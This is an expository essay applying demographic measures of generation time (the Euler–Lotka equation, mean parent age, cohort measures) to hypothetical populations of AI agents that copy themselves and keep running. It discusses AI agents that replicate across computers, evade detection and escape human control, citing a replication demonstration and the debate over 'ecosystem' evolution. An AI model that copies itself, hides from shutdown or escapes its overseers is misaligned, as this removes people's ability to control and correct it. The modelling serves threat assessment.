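# Generation time in populations of AI agents that copy themselves and do not die

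## What generation time measures, and the agent population in question

Generation time is the average time between one generation and the next in a line of descent. In human populations it is usually between 20 and 30 years. Ecologists use it to compare the pace of life across species, to calculate rates of evolution and to judge how close a species is to extinction (Staerk, Conde and colleagues, 2019, *Performance of generation time approximations for extinction risk assessments*). The Red List of threatened species, for example, measures a species' decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer.

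The concept of generation time fits software that copies itself badly. Suppose that every agent (a running AI system) in a population, including each new copy, runs forever and copies itself once a day on average. Under one of demographers' three standard definitions, this population's generation time is one day, and under the other two it is infinite. The three definitions nearly agree for a population that barely grows and whose members die, but they give very different values when the population grows fast and its members keep running.

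### Survivorship, copying and growth

An agent that starts another running instance of itself is the parent, and the new instance is the copy. Two functions of age describe an agent's life. Survivorship, l(x), is the probability that an agent is still running at age x, counting from the moment it started. The copying rate, m(x), is the number of copies per unit time that an agent of age x makes while it runs. Multiplying the two and adding up over all ages gives R0, the mean number of copies an agent makes over its whole life (the integrals here all run from age zero upwards without limit):

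R0 = ∫ l(x) m(x) dx

R0 does not depend on when an agent makes its copies. An agent that makes two copies in its first hour and one that makes two copies in its tenth year both have an R0 of 2, though the first kind will soon far outnumber the second. Timing affects the population's exponential growth rate, r. A population of N agents growing at rate r reaches N·e^(rt) after a time t.

The Euler–Lotka equation connects r to the two functions of age. Leonhard Euler found a special case of it in 1760, and Alfred Lotka the general form in the early twentieth century. The derivation is short. Let B(t) be the number of copies that start per unit time at moment t. Agents that are now of age x started at moment t − x, when copies were starting at the rate B(t − x). A share l(x) of them still run, and each of those makes copies at the rate m(x). Every new copy has a parent of some age, so adding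 up over all ages of parent gives the whole flow of new copies:

B(t) = ∫ B(t − x) l(x) m(x) dx

In a population that grows at a steady rate, B(t) is proportional to e^(rt). Put that into both sides, divide by e^(rt), and what remains is the Euler–Lotka equation:

1 = ∫ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) dx

The right-hand side falls as r rises, so only one real value of r can satisfy the equation. When r is zero, the right-hand side equals R0, so a population grows when R0 is above 1 and shrinks when R0 is below 1.

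The simplest case has constant rates. Every agent, whatever its age, makes b copies per unit time and has a chance d per unit time of stopping for good, from whatever cause. Survivorship is then e^(−dx), the integral comes to b/(r + d), and the equation gives

r = b − d  and  R0 = b/d

The growth rate is b − d because each agent adds b new agents per unit time while the population loses d per agent. An agent runs for 1/d on average and makes b copies per unit time, so it makes b/d copies in its lifetime. The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers and a copying rate of one per day.

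| Shutdown rate d (per day) | Mean running time | R0 | Growth rate r (per day) | Doubling time (ln 2 / r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 2 | 0.5 | 33.3 hours |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 10 | 0.9 | 18.5 hours |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 100 | 0.99 | 16.8 hours |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 1 | 16.6 hours |

From the second row to the third, the shutdown rate drops tenfold and R0 rises tenfold, but the growth rate rises by only a tenth. The extra ninety copies per agent come late, when the agent's early copies already have so many descendants that more copies from the original parent add little. The same effect produces the puzzle in the last row, where R0 is infinite but growth is quite ordinary.

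When the rates at each age stay fixed, a growing population settles into a stable age distribution, in which the share of agents at each age no longer changes. Agents of age x started when the population was e^(−rx) times its current size, and a share l(x) of them survive, so their share of the population is proportional to e^(−rx) l(x). With constant rates this becomes e^(−bx), because r + d equals b. For a given b, the age distribution therefore doesn't depend on the shutdown rate. In every row of the table, including the one where agents never stop, about 63% of agents are less than a day old and about 5% are more than three days old.

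### The three standard definitions

Staerk and colleagues trace each definition to its origin. The population parent age, T, from Leslie in 1966, is the mean age of the parents of the copies being made now in a population with a stable age distribution. The cohort parent age, T_C, from Dublin and Lotka in 1925, is the mean age of the parent at the time of copying, averaged over all the copies ever made by agents that started at the same moment. The R0 growth time, T_R, from Birch in 1948, is the time a population with a stable age distribution takes to grow by a factor of R0, which equals ln R0 divided by r.

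In the population described at the start of this section, T is one day, while T_C and T_R are infinite. The doubling time is 16.6 hours, which differs from all three.

The choice of measure matters even for animals. Staerk and colleagues compared Leslie's measure with seven others, using simulated populations and life tables (records of survival and births at each age) for 58 mammal species. A measure that left out only the population's growth rate did fairly well, but it was too long for growing populations and too short for shrinking ones. In trial Red List assessments of ten species, the team underestimated the threat in 10% to 90% of cases, depending on the approximation. Their simulated populations grew or shrank by at most a tenth per time step. A population of agents that copy themselves daily could multiply by 2.7 in a day, so an error that is tolerable for mammals can grow without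 limit.

Staerk and colleagues used Leslie's measure as their benchmark because it requires the fewest assumptions and allows for overlapping generations. Those are good reasons to start with it for agents too, though a measure that suits an extinction assessment may not suit a question about how fast a population adapts.

### Agents that keep running

Counting generations requires a rule for what qualifies as one member of the population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a usable one. They count active AI systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model over the internet. Moving a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to another computer adds a member only if it results in another active system that can help to add more. A controller and its subagents count as one member when they act as one system. *Self-Replicating Language Models*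 (2026) sets a similar condition for calling a language model alive in Darwin's sense: its offspring must also reproduce, and the variation among them must be heritable.

Crawley and Tanaka also allow a population to grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running, or by the joint effort of many agents. Measuring generation time requires a parent for every new member, and a recruit has none. The population considered here therefore grows only when one agent starts one copy of itself.

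These agents keep running after they copy themselves, so generations overlap, with a parent, its copies and their copies all running and copying at the same time. They also copy repeatedly. An annual plant, which sets seed once and dies, has a generation time of a year by any definition, but an agent that copies itself forty times becomes a parent at forty ages, which a single figure has to average somehow. The agents may also change, either when they copy or while they run. Some already change while they run. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If such an agent passes on those refinements, a copy made on its hundredth day may differ a good deal from one made on its first.

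An immortal agent has a shutdown rate of zero. An ageless agent can be shut down, but its risk of shutdown does not rise as it gets older. The two are easy to confuse because software does not wear out, but they differ in lifespan, which matters most here. An ageless agent with a shutdown rate of one in a hundred per day runs for 100 days on average and makes a finite number of copies.

In practice, agents stop for reasons that have little to do with wear. Crawley and Tanaka list agents that exhaust their compute budgets, lose access to resources, are detected or are shut down. An agent runs only while someone pays for its processors or fails to notice their use, and either arrangement can end on any day. Immortality is therefore a limiting case, useful because it shows how the definitions of generation time differ. Agelessness, meaning a shutdown rate that does not change with age, is the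 more plausible approximation. It can also fail, since an agent that starts with a fixed budget and spends it steadily will stop at a predictable age, so its shutdown rate is close to zero for most of its life and jumps at the end.

The constant-rate model above has a direct counterpart in Crawley and Tanaka's baseline case. During an interval of length τ, each agent makes one attempt to add members. The attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members over the same interval:

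τ dN/dt = N (κq − μ)

So the copying rate b is κq/τ and the shutdown rate d is μ/τ. Crawley and Tanaka find that the population grows when q exceeds μ/κ, or equivalently when R0 exceeds 1. In their main model the agents collaborate, and their chance of success rises with their number. Growth per agent then depends on population size, so a small group dies out while a large group of the same agents grows. A model with constant rates leaves out this effect. It also allows an agent to make a copy the instant it starts, which no real agent could do.

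Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy and do not claim that it makes precise predictions about real populations. Ecologists have published the ages at which members reproduce and die for 58 mammals, but nobody appears to have published such a table for AI agents. Numbers for agent populations are illustrations unless they have a named source.

### Why the length of a generation matters

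Interest in generation time comes largely from a dispute about how fast AI could evolve. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that "evolvable AI", AI systems that undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the team expects that such evolution could outpace biological evolution, because AI systems could inherit traits that their parents acquired and could improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Steels called the potential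 speed "deeply alarming". The team's two reasons concern how much can change from parent to copy, but the amount of change in a year also depends on how many generations occur in that year.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that humans still control how AI systems reproduce, which makes their evolution a form of domestication. Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive and has a language model write a new version of it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. He does think it plausible that AI systems will one day reproduce in the wild, and grants that they would then be very hard to stamp out.

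Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, countered that breeders can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, which could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. Boudry has the stronger argument for now, since AI systems in experiments still copy themselves under conditions humans set. But the disagreement is mostly about how long humans will keep that control. In demographic terms, a breeder sets the copying and shutdown rates, whereas in an ecosystem they depend on the agents and on whatever resists them. The Euler–Lotka equation holds in either case.

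Boudry argues that a drive for self-preservation or dominance must come from a programmer or from "thousands of generations of blind selection"; in the later essay, the figure is millions of rounds. In May 2026 the security lab Palisade Research demonstrated AI agents that copied themselves from computer to computer. In one test run, each successful copy took about 50 minutes on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. If a generation took 50 minutes, a thousand generations would pass in about five weeks and a million in about 95 years. The time needed for such selection therefore depends heavily on whether thousands or millions is the right figure, and on whether 50 minutes is a generation at all. The 50-minute average doesn't show how long each agent would have kept running or how many more copies it would have made.

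Zhou and Freeman (2026) give a newer, much slower estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October. They suggest that a small model spreading across household devices might have a doubling time of days. This estimate is for a replicator that does not yet exist, and a doubling time is not the same as the interval between copies. With an illustrative doubling time of three days, the growth rate is 0.23 per day. If no agent ever stops, each one copies itself every 4.3 days on average. If agents run for only five days on average, each must make a copy every 2.3 days to produce the same growth. Converting a doubling time into a generation time therefore also requires the shutdown rate.

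## Mean age of parents in a growing population

Population parent age, T, is the mean age of the agents that are making copies at this moment, with each agent counted once for every copy it makes. Its formula follows from the Euler–Lotka equation, in which e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) is the fraction of the copies starting now, per unit of age, that have parents of age x. These fractions add up to one, so they form a probability distribution of parents' ages, with the mean

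T = ∫ x e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) dx

Here x is the age being averaged. Survivorship l(x) leaves out agents that have stopped, and m(x) gives more weight to ages at which agents copy faster. The growth term, e^(−rx), gives more weight to young parents because there are more of them. If a population grows at 0.9 per day, new agents outnumber three-day-old agents fifteen to one, even if all the older agents still run.

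### Constant rates

With a constant copying rate b and a constant shutdown rate d, agents of every age copy equally fast, so parents' ages follow the stable age distribution, which is proportional to e^(−bx) and has the mean

T = 1/b

The mean age of parents, T, does not depend on the shutdown rate. If agents copy themselves once a day on average, T is one day whether they run for an average of two days or forever. Half of new copies have a parent less than 16.6 hours old.

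Shutdowns lower the mean age of parents by removing agents before they can grow old and copy again. They also slow the population's growth, which raises the mean age because young agents then outnumber old ones by less. When the risk of shutdown is the same at every age, the two effects cancel exactly for any copying schedule, because the equation then contains the growth rate r and the shutdown rate d only as the sum r + d. Raising d therefore lowers r by the same amount and leaves the parents' ages unchanged.

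T can exceed the average lifespan. If agents copy once a day but have a shutdown rate of two per day, they run for half a day on average and their numbers fall, yet the mean age of parents is one day. Older agents were created when the population was larger, which makes up for the many that have shut down.

For agents that do not die, l(x) is 1 at every age, and the integral would be infinite without the growth term. The growth term shrinks faster than x rises, so T stays finite.

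### Copying at fixed intervals, and after a delay

Suppose now that making a copy takes a time h, and that an agent begins its next copy as soon as it finishes the last. It then makes copies at ages h, 2h, 3h and so on, forever. The Euler–Lotka equation becomes a sum:

e^(−rh) + e^(−2rh) + e^(−3rh) + … = 1

This holds when e^(−rh) is one half, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The population therefore doubles every h, as it must if every agent adds one more in that time. Half the parents are of age h, a quarter are of age 2h and an eighth are of age 3h, which gives

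T = h (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2h

If h is 50 minutes, the average time per copy in the Palisade test run, the population doubles every 50 minutes but the mean parent age is 100 minutes. A thousand generations would then take about ten weeks, twice as long as with 50-minute generations. If agents copied themselves at the same average rate but at random times, T would be 50 minutes and the population would double every 35 minutes. Some agents would copy themselves almost at once, and in a growing population early copies contribute more to growth than later ones.

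An agent may also need time before it can copy at all, for instance to load its weights or to find another computer. Let a be this start-up time. The agent makes no copies before age a, and copies at a constant rate b from then on. If no agent ever stops, the Euler–Lotka equation gives

r = b e^(−ra)  and  T = a + 1/r

The left-hand equation cannot be solved for r with ordinary algebra, but r can be found by trial and error in a few rounds. The table gives illustrative values for agents that copy themselves once a day after they have started up.

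| Start-up time a | Growth rate r (per day) | Mean parent age T | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 day | 0.69 days |
| 0.1 days | 0.913 | 1.20 days | 0.76 days |
| 1 day | 0.567 | 2.76 days | 1.22 days |
| 10 days | 0.175 | 15.7 days | 3.97 days |

A short start-up delay adds about twice its length to T, because it postpones every agent's first copy and also slows growth, which gives older parents more weight. With a delay of one day, an agent makes its first copy at an average age of two days, but T is 2.76 days because it also includes later copies.

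Populations with the same doubling time can have different values of T. Zhou and Freeman's hypothetical household replicator has an illustrative doubling time of three days. If its agents copy themselves at random times, T equals the average interval between an agent's copies, which is 4.3 days if agents never stop and 2.3 days if they run for five days on average. If they copy themselves at fixed intervals and never stop, T is six days. Over a year, a typical line of descent would pass through about 84, 157 or 61 generations, respectively.

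### Tracing one line of descent backwards

T is also the mean time between copying events in an agent's ancestry. Bienvenu and Legendre (2015) define generation time this way in *A New Approach to the Generation Time in Matrix Population Models*. They trace ancestry backwards because an individual has one parent but may have many descendants. The ancestral line of an agent running today follows that agent back to when it started, then its parent back to when the parent started, and so on.

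Their models sort a population into classes, such as sizes or stages of life, and move time forward in steps. Take an individual now in class i. The chance that the line was in class j one step earlier is the share of class i that came from class j, whether by survival or by reproduction. Repeating this step gives a Markov chain, a random walk in which the next move depends only on the present position. Over many steps, a certain fraction of the moves go from an offspring to its parent. If that fraction is one in three, reproductive events are three steps apart on average. In general, the mean time between them is

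T = λvw / (vFw)

In this formula:

- λ is the factor by which the population grows in one time step.
- w is a column of numbers, the share of the population in each class once those shares have settled.
- v is a row of numbers, the reproductive value of each class, meaning how much one member contributes to the future population relative to members of other classes.
- F is the table of new individuals that one member of each class adds to each class in one time step. Survival has its own table, S, and the two add up to the full model.
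- vw is the sum, over all classes, of reproductive value times share.
- vFw is the same sum for the new individuals that the population produces in one step.

In a simple invented example, an agent spends its first day starting up and then makes one copy a day forever, so it copies at ages of two days, three days and so on. Starting from a single new agent, the population on successive days is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the Fibonacci numbers, and the growth factor λ settles at 1.618. New agents then make up 38.2% of the population and established agents 61.8%. An established agent has 1.618 times the reproductive value of a new one, so if a new agent's value is 1, vw is 0.382 + 0.618 × 1.618, or 1.382. Only established agents copy, once a day each, so vFw is 0.618. The formula gives T = 1.618 × 1.382 / 0.618, or 3.62 days.

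The backward walk gives the same answer. The first step, from a new agent to its established parent, goes back one day. Each further step back has a 38.2% chance of reaching the day when the parent was itself new, so reaching that day takes another 1/0.382 days, or 2.62 days, on average. Adding the first day gives 3.62 days.

Bienvenu and Legendre apply their method to the teasel, a plant with six stages: dormant seeds in their first and second years, small, medium and large rosettes, and flowering plants. A flowering plant's offspring can be first-year dormant seeds or rosettes of any size by the next count. Going back along a line of descent, these four kinds of reproductive step make up 6.67%, 0.45%, 22.85% and 4.39% of all yearly steps. Together they make up 34.36%, so a reproductive step occurs on average once every 1/0.3436 = 2.91 years.

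The teasel also shows why the method counts moves between classes instead of visits to the newborn class. A medium rosette may be a new plant, or an older one that has grown or stayed the same size, so counting every visit to that class would add generations that never happened. The problem is worse for agents that can copy themselves as soon as they start, since parents and copies may then share a class. Bienvenu and Legendre's formula handles this by treating survival and reproduction as separate moves even when they lead to the same class. With one class, the formula reduces to λ divided by the number of copies per agent per step. If each agent makes one copy per step and never stops, the population doubles every step, so T is 2/1, or two steps, which matches the 2h of the fixed schedule.

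In these models, T equals the mean age of parents because averaging over many lines of descent at one moment gives the same result as averaging along one line over a long time. Bienvenu and Legendre caution that the two averages may differ outside such models. Their formula also implies that faster copying increases growth by an amount proportional to 1/T.

*A general formula for the generation time* (Bienvenu, Demetrius and Legendre, 2013), an earlier version of the work, treats an organism's body as a vehicle for its germ cells, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Generation time is then the mean time before the germ cells change vehicle. For an agent, the vehicle is one running instance, and the germ cells correspond to whatever passes to the copy, such as weights, prompts or stored memory. T is the average time that this information spends in one instance before moving to the next,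 measured back along the ancestry of agents running now.

### Generation numbers of the agents alive at one time

Numbering the generations shows how far they overlap. The founder is generation 0, its direct copies are generation 1, their copies are generation 2, and so on. On the fixed schedule, one founder becomes 1,024 agents after ten rounds of copying. Of these, one is in generation 0, ten are in generation 1, 252 are in generation 5 and one is in generation 10. The mean generation number is 5, so the average is one generation every two rounds, as T = 2h predicts.

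With constant rates, the spread follows from a simple balance. Let n_k(t) be the expected number of agents of generation k running at time t. That number rises at the rate b·n_(k−1), as the previous generation makes copies, and falls at the rate d·n_k, as agents stop. Starting from one founder, the solution is

n_k(t) = e^(−dt) (bt)^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Adding up over all generations gives e^((b−d)t), the expected population. The share in generation k is therefore

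e^(−bt) (bt)^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution with mean bt. It again does not depend on the shutdown rate, because shutdowns reduce every generation by the same factor. The mean generation number rises by b per unit time, or one generation every T.

The same counts for immortal agents appear in *A law of the iterated logarithm for iterated random walks* (Iksanov, Kabluchko and Kotelnikova, 2022), a mathematical study of branching populations. In its model, individuals reproduce at a rate of one per unit time from birth and never stop. The expected number born into generation k by time t is t^k/k!.

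The table illustrates this for immortal agents that each copy once a day on average. It shows the tenth day, when bt is 10 and the expected population is 22,026.

| Generation number | Expected number of agents |
|---|---|
| 0 (the founder) | 1 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 833 |
| 10 | 2,756 |
| 15 | 765 |
| 20 | 41 |
| 25 | 0.6 |

About 73% of the agents are between 7 and 13 generations from the founder. The founder is still running and still copies itself about once a day, and each of its new copies belongs to generation 1. On the same day, agents in generation 19 are producing generation 20, so two copies that start in the same minute may be many generations apart.

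The longest chain of copies is much longer than the average one. When every agent is equally likely to make the next copy, the family tree is a random recursive tree. *A random recursive tree model with doubling events* (2025) uses the known result that the deepest generation in such a tree grows like e × ln N, where N is the number of agents and e is 2.718. Since ln N grows like bt, the longest chain eventually gains generations 2.7 times as fast as the average. At 22,026 agents the formula gives 27, which is a little too high, since the table shows an expected number of agents below one in generation 25.

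These figures are expected values, and the size of any one population depends heavily on chance. In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury derive the distribution of sizes in Udny Yule's model of the growth of biological genera, in which an old species persists after giving rise to a new one. The size after a time t has a geometric distribution with mean e^(bt). The population in the table therefore has a one-in-ten chance of having fewer than about 2,300 agents on the tenth day and a one-in-ten chance of having more than about 50,700. Most of this variation comes from the first few days, when a founder that takes two days to make its first copy delays all later growth.

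Luck also affects the average generation number. The Poisson shares hold for many such populations pooled together, where the large ones contribute most of the agents. An agent picked at random from a single population has a slightly shorter ancestry. Cheek and Johnston (2022), in *Ancestral reproductive bias in branching processes*, calculate how often reproductive events occur along the ancestry of one sampled cell. They treat a dividing cell as replaced by two new ones, which counts every division, so their number must be halved to count only moves from a copy to its parent. Without shutdowns, the halved result gives a mean generation number of

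bt / (1 − e^(−bt)) − 1

On the tenth day the count is about 9 generations instead of 10. The difference arises early, while the population is small. When n agents are running, they make nb copies per unit time in total, and each copy has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being on the sampled agent's line. The line therefore moves to a new copy at the rate bn/(n + 1), which is half of b when the founder is alone and close to b once there are many agents. The gap stays at about one generation however long the population grows, so it has little effect on a count of hundreds.

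### Is one day a fair figure for agents that live forever?

A mean parent age of one day seems to misdescribe an agent that does not die. An agent that has copied itself daily for 100 days has made about 100 copies, at an average age of about 50 days, and will keep copying indefinitely. For this agent, one day is only the average time between copies.

In the illustrative population, agents more than ten days old make only about one in 22,000 of the copies starting now. Every agent will reach that age, but by then the population will have grown about 22,000-fold. The average age of a new copy's parent is one day, so the figure is correct as a description of where new agents come from.

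T can stay short even if older agents copy faster. Suppose an agent's copying rate rises in proportion to its age, so that it makes one copy a day at an age of one day and ten a day at an age of ten days. If no agent stops, the Euler–Lotka equation gives a growth rate of 1 per day and a T of two days. This is only double the mean parent age in the model where age gives no advantage, because the population grows exponentially while the copying rate rises linearly with age.

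*The two-clock problem in population dynamics* (Öcal and Stumpf, 2025) explains why the agent's view and the population's view differ by distinguishing two kinds of lineage. A forward lineage starts with the founder and picks one descendant at random in each generation, while a backward lineage starts with an individual alive now and goes back through its ancestors. Individuals that reproduced early or often appear more often in backward lineages because they have more living descendants. Over a long time, the number of generations per unit time along a backward lineage approaches one divided by the mean generation length on that lineage, which is why T is useful for converting days into generations.

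The difference between the two directions is extreme for immortal agents. An immortal agent never finishes making copies, so nobody can pick one of them at random with equal chances. Tracing a copy back to its parent avoids this problem, because every agent except the founder has exactly one parent and started at a definite moment. Öcal and Stumpf's general results also exclude populations in which offspring numbers vary too widely, but the constant-rate calculation above doesn't depend on those results.

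The objection does hold for questions about a single agent. Bienvenu and Legendre suggest using T to study evolutionary processes, and a measure that follows a cohort through life to study individuals. T gives almost no information about whether the original version of an agent is still running, or how many more copies one undetected agent will make. In the illustrative population, the founder is still present on the thousandth day.

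T also depends on steady growth. A new population has no old parents yet, but this matters only briefly. With constant rates and one founder, the mean age of the agents after a time t, including the founder, is (1 − e^(−bt))/b, which reaches 95% of its final value after three days in the illustrative case. A slowdown in growth has a more lasting effect, because young agents then outnumber old ones by less and the average age of parents rises.

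## Measures that follow agents over a whole life

The mean age of parents in a growing population, T, can stay at one day while every agent runs for years. The cohort parent age, T_C, and the R0 growth time, T_R, depend on how long agents run, because both count every copy an agent makes before it stops. They are therefore better suited than T to some questions about individual agents and lifetime copying, but neither is finite when agents never stop.

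### Cohort parent age

T_C averages the parent's age over every copy that a batch of agents started together will ever make:

T_C = ∫ x l(x) m(x) dx / ∫ l(x) m(x) dx

The lower integral is R0. Unlike the formula for T, this one has no growth term e^(−rx), so a copy made on an agent's thousandth day has the same weight as a copy made on its first. With constant rates, the upper integral is b/d² and the lower one is b/d, which gives

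T_C = 1/d

T_C therefore depends only on the shutdown rate, while T, which is 1/b, depends only on the copying rate. In *A Unifying Framework for Estimating Generation Time in Age-Structured Populations*, Jonasson, Harkonen and colleagues (2022) found the same contrast in hypothetical animals that could breed for up to 20 years. When they fixed yearly survival at 0.8 and raised fertility from 0.1 to 0.5 offspring a year, T_C stayed at 4.77 years and T fell. When they fixed fertility at 0.5 and raised survival from 0.5 to 0.8, T stayed at 2.96 years and T_C rose.

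T_C is also the average time between one generation and the next in the family tree, if every agent that will ever belong to a generation has equal weight. For example, if agents copy once a day and have a shutdown rate of 0.1 per day, R0 is 10. On average, a founder's ten or so copies start on day 10 and their copies start on day 20. Generation 10 will eventually contain about 10 billion agents, with an average starting date of day 100. About 39 of them are already running on day 7. These early agents are a tiny fraction of their generation, but in a growing population the early members of each generation produce nearly all the descendants.

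### Averaging over copies or over parents

With constant rates, T_C equals the agents' mean lifespan, 1/d. If T_C were the age at which a typical parent makes its copies, agents would, on average, make copies at the age at which they stop. Bienvenu (2019), in *The Equivocal Mean Age of Parents in a Cohort*, calls this absurd and traces it to a common misreading of T_C. T_C is an average over offspring, but many textbooks describe it in words that suggest an average over parents.

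For example, one agent might run for two days and another for ten, each making a copy of itself at the end of every day. The mean age of the parent over all 12 copies is about 4.8 days. The short-lived agent's mean age at copying is 1.5 days and the long-lived agent's is 5.5 days, so the mean over the two parents is 3.5 days. The mean over copies is higher because the long-lived agent makes ten of the 12 copies but is only one of the two parents.

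Bienvenu's alternative, the mean age at reproduction τ, is an average over parents. Pick an agent at random from all those that make at least one copy, and average the ages at which it makes its copies. The expected value of that average is τ. With constant rates,

τ = ½ (1/d + 1/(b + d))

When the copying rate is constant, a parent's copies are spread evenly over its life, so its mean age when making them is half its lifespan. An agent that copies at least once makes its first copy after 1/(b + d) on average. Because its shutdown rate does not change with age, it then runs for another 1/d on average, as a new agent would. τ is therefore half the sum of these two periods.

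τ is three quarters of T_C when R0 is 1, and it falls towards half of T_C as R0 rises. If each agent makes one copy a day and the shutdown rate is 0.1 per day, τ is 5.5 days and T_C is 10 days.

T_C can exceed the mean lifespan. If agents need a start-up time a before they can copy themselves, T_C becomes a + 1/d, but the mean lifespan is still 1/d. Agents that stop during start-up shorten the mean lifespan but make no copies, so they do not affect T_C.

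Differences in lifespan have a much larger effect. Suppose 99 of every 100 agents are shut down after exactly one day, while the other escapes notice and runs for 1,000 days. All copy once a day on average while they run. The mean lifespan is 11 days, and agents that make at least one copy run for 17 days on average. T_C is 455 days, because the survivor makes about 90% of the copies. Bienvenu's τ is 8.4 days. T is one day, because the population grows by about 14% a day and the survivor's later copies are a negligible share of those being made at any moment. In a published model of a tropical palm, *Astrocaryum mexicanum*, Bienvenu likewise found a T_C longer than the expected lifespan of the plants that reproduce.

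Bienvenu computed both measures for 3,871 published models of plant and animal populations to see how often the distinction matters in practice. Most of these models have no simple formula for τ, so he estimated it by simulating individual lives. The two measures differed by 20.6% of T_C on average, and by more than 30% in one model out of four. In half of the models, using T_C as the age of a typical parent would overestimate that age by more than about 25%. Agents that make many copies in a lifetime would fall at the high end of this range or beyond it, since under the constant-rate formulas the difference is 45% when R0 is 10 and close to 50% when R0 is 100.

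The two measures also rest on different assumptions. Bienvenu notes that the usual interpretation of T_C requires individuals to live and reproduce independently of one another, while the formula for τ requires births to occur at random times. Agents that share a computing budget would violate the first assumption, and agents that copy on a fixed schedule would violate the second.

### R0 growth time

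Setting the growth factor e^(rt) equal to R0 and taking logarithms gives the R0 growth time:

T_R = ln R0 / r

With constant rates this is ln(b/d) / (b − d).

The choice of R0 as the factor comes from populations whose generations do not overlap. In an annual plant, each generation is R0 times as large as the one before, so growth by a factor of R0 takes one generation. For a population with overlapping generations, T_R is the generation length that a population without overlap would need to have the same R0 and growth rate. T_R converts between growth per generation and growth per unit time, the two rates that Öcal and Stumpf distinguish.

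T_R does not predict when a particular generation arrives. With one copy a day and a shutdown rate of 0.1 per day, as before, T_R is 2.56 days. On day 25.6, the expected number of running agents descended from one founder reaches 10 billion. The population has then grown tenfold ten times, which is ten generations by T_R. But the average agent running on that day is about 26 generations from the founder, because T is one day. Generation 10 will eventually total 10 billion agents too, but most of them will not have started by day 25.6.

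People use T_R when they care about a population's size, not its ancestry. *Feeding Appropriate Nutrients during the Adult Stage to Promote the Growth*, a laboratory study of the fruit moth *Carposina sasakii*, defines the mean generation time this way, alongside R0 and the growth rate. R0 also determines how much copying must be blocked to stop growth. If R0 is 10, more than 90% of the copying attempts that would have succeeded must be blocked. Someone who has measured only the growth rate cannot use T_R to find R0, because calculating T_R requires R0.

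R0 can also be ambiguous when copies start out different. *The Cohort Net Reproductive Rate* (Coste, Sait and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes R0 in the strict sense, which is the growth of a population from one generation to the next, from the mean lifetime offspring of individuals born at the same time. The two are equal when all newborns are of one type, as in the constant-rate model. They can differ when newborns come in several types and a parent's type affects its offspring's type, as might happen if agents with large computing budgets passed large budgets on to their copies.

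In an example with two types, Coste and colleagues obtained two values of R0, 1.0792 for growth per generation and 1.0852 for mean lifetime offspring. The population grows by 5% a year, so T_R is 1.56 years with the first value and 1.68 years with the second. The gap is modest, but anyone who calculates T_R for a mixed population of agents has to state which R0 they used.

### Why T_R lies between T and T_C

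In a growing population, T is never longer than T_R, and T_R is never longer than T_C. The proof needs only the Euler–Lotka equation and Jensen's inequality, which states that for a function whose graph curves upwards, such as e^x, the average of the values is at least as large as the value at the average. For example, the average of e^0 and e^2 is 4.19, while e^1 is 2.72.

To compare T_R with T_C, divide l(x) m(x) by R0. The result is the distribution of parents' ages over all the copies that a cohort makes, and its mean is T_C. Dividing the Euler–Lotka equation by R0 shows that the average of e^(−rx) over this distribution equals 1/R0. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least e^(−r·T_C), so

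1/R0 ≥ e^(−r·T_C), and therefore ln R0 ≤ r·T_C

Dividing by r, which is positive in a growing population, gives T_R ≤ T_C.

To compare T with T_R, use the distribution of the ages of parents in the growing population, e^(−rx) l(x) m(x), which has the mean T. Averaging e^(rx) over this distribution cancels the growth term and leaves the integral of l(x) m(x), which is R0. Jensen's inequality now gives

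R0 ≥ e^(r·T), and therefore ln R0 ≥ r·T

Dividing by r gives T ≤ T_R.

In a shrinking population, r is negative, so dividing by it reverses both inequalities. For agents that copy at a rate of one per day and shut down at a rate of two per day, T is 1 day, T_R is 0.69 days and T_C is 0.5 days. The three measures are equal if all parents are the same age when they copy, and they converge as the growth rate approaches zero.

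Jonasson and colleagues also used Jensen's inequality to prove this ordering for models with yearly age classes and a maximum lifespan. To their knowledge, nobody had strictly proved before that T_R lies between the other two. Epidemiologists already knew half of the result in another form. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) showed that treating all intervals between infections as equal to their mean gives the largest R0 compatible with a given growth rate. This is the inequality T_R ≤ T_C, rearranged as R0 ≤ e^(r·T_C).

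For agents that keep running, this upper limit on R0 is too loose to be useful. With a growth rate of 0.9 per day and a T_C of 10 days, the limit is about 8,100, but the true value is 10.

The ordering does not determine where T_R lies between the other two measures. In 1972 the demographer Ansley Coale suggested that in human populations it is about halfway, so that T_R ≈ (T + T_C)/2. Bienvenu and Legendre compared the measures in six species, including humans, killer whales and desert tortoises, and found that this rule does not hold in general.

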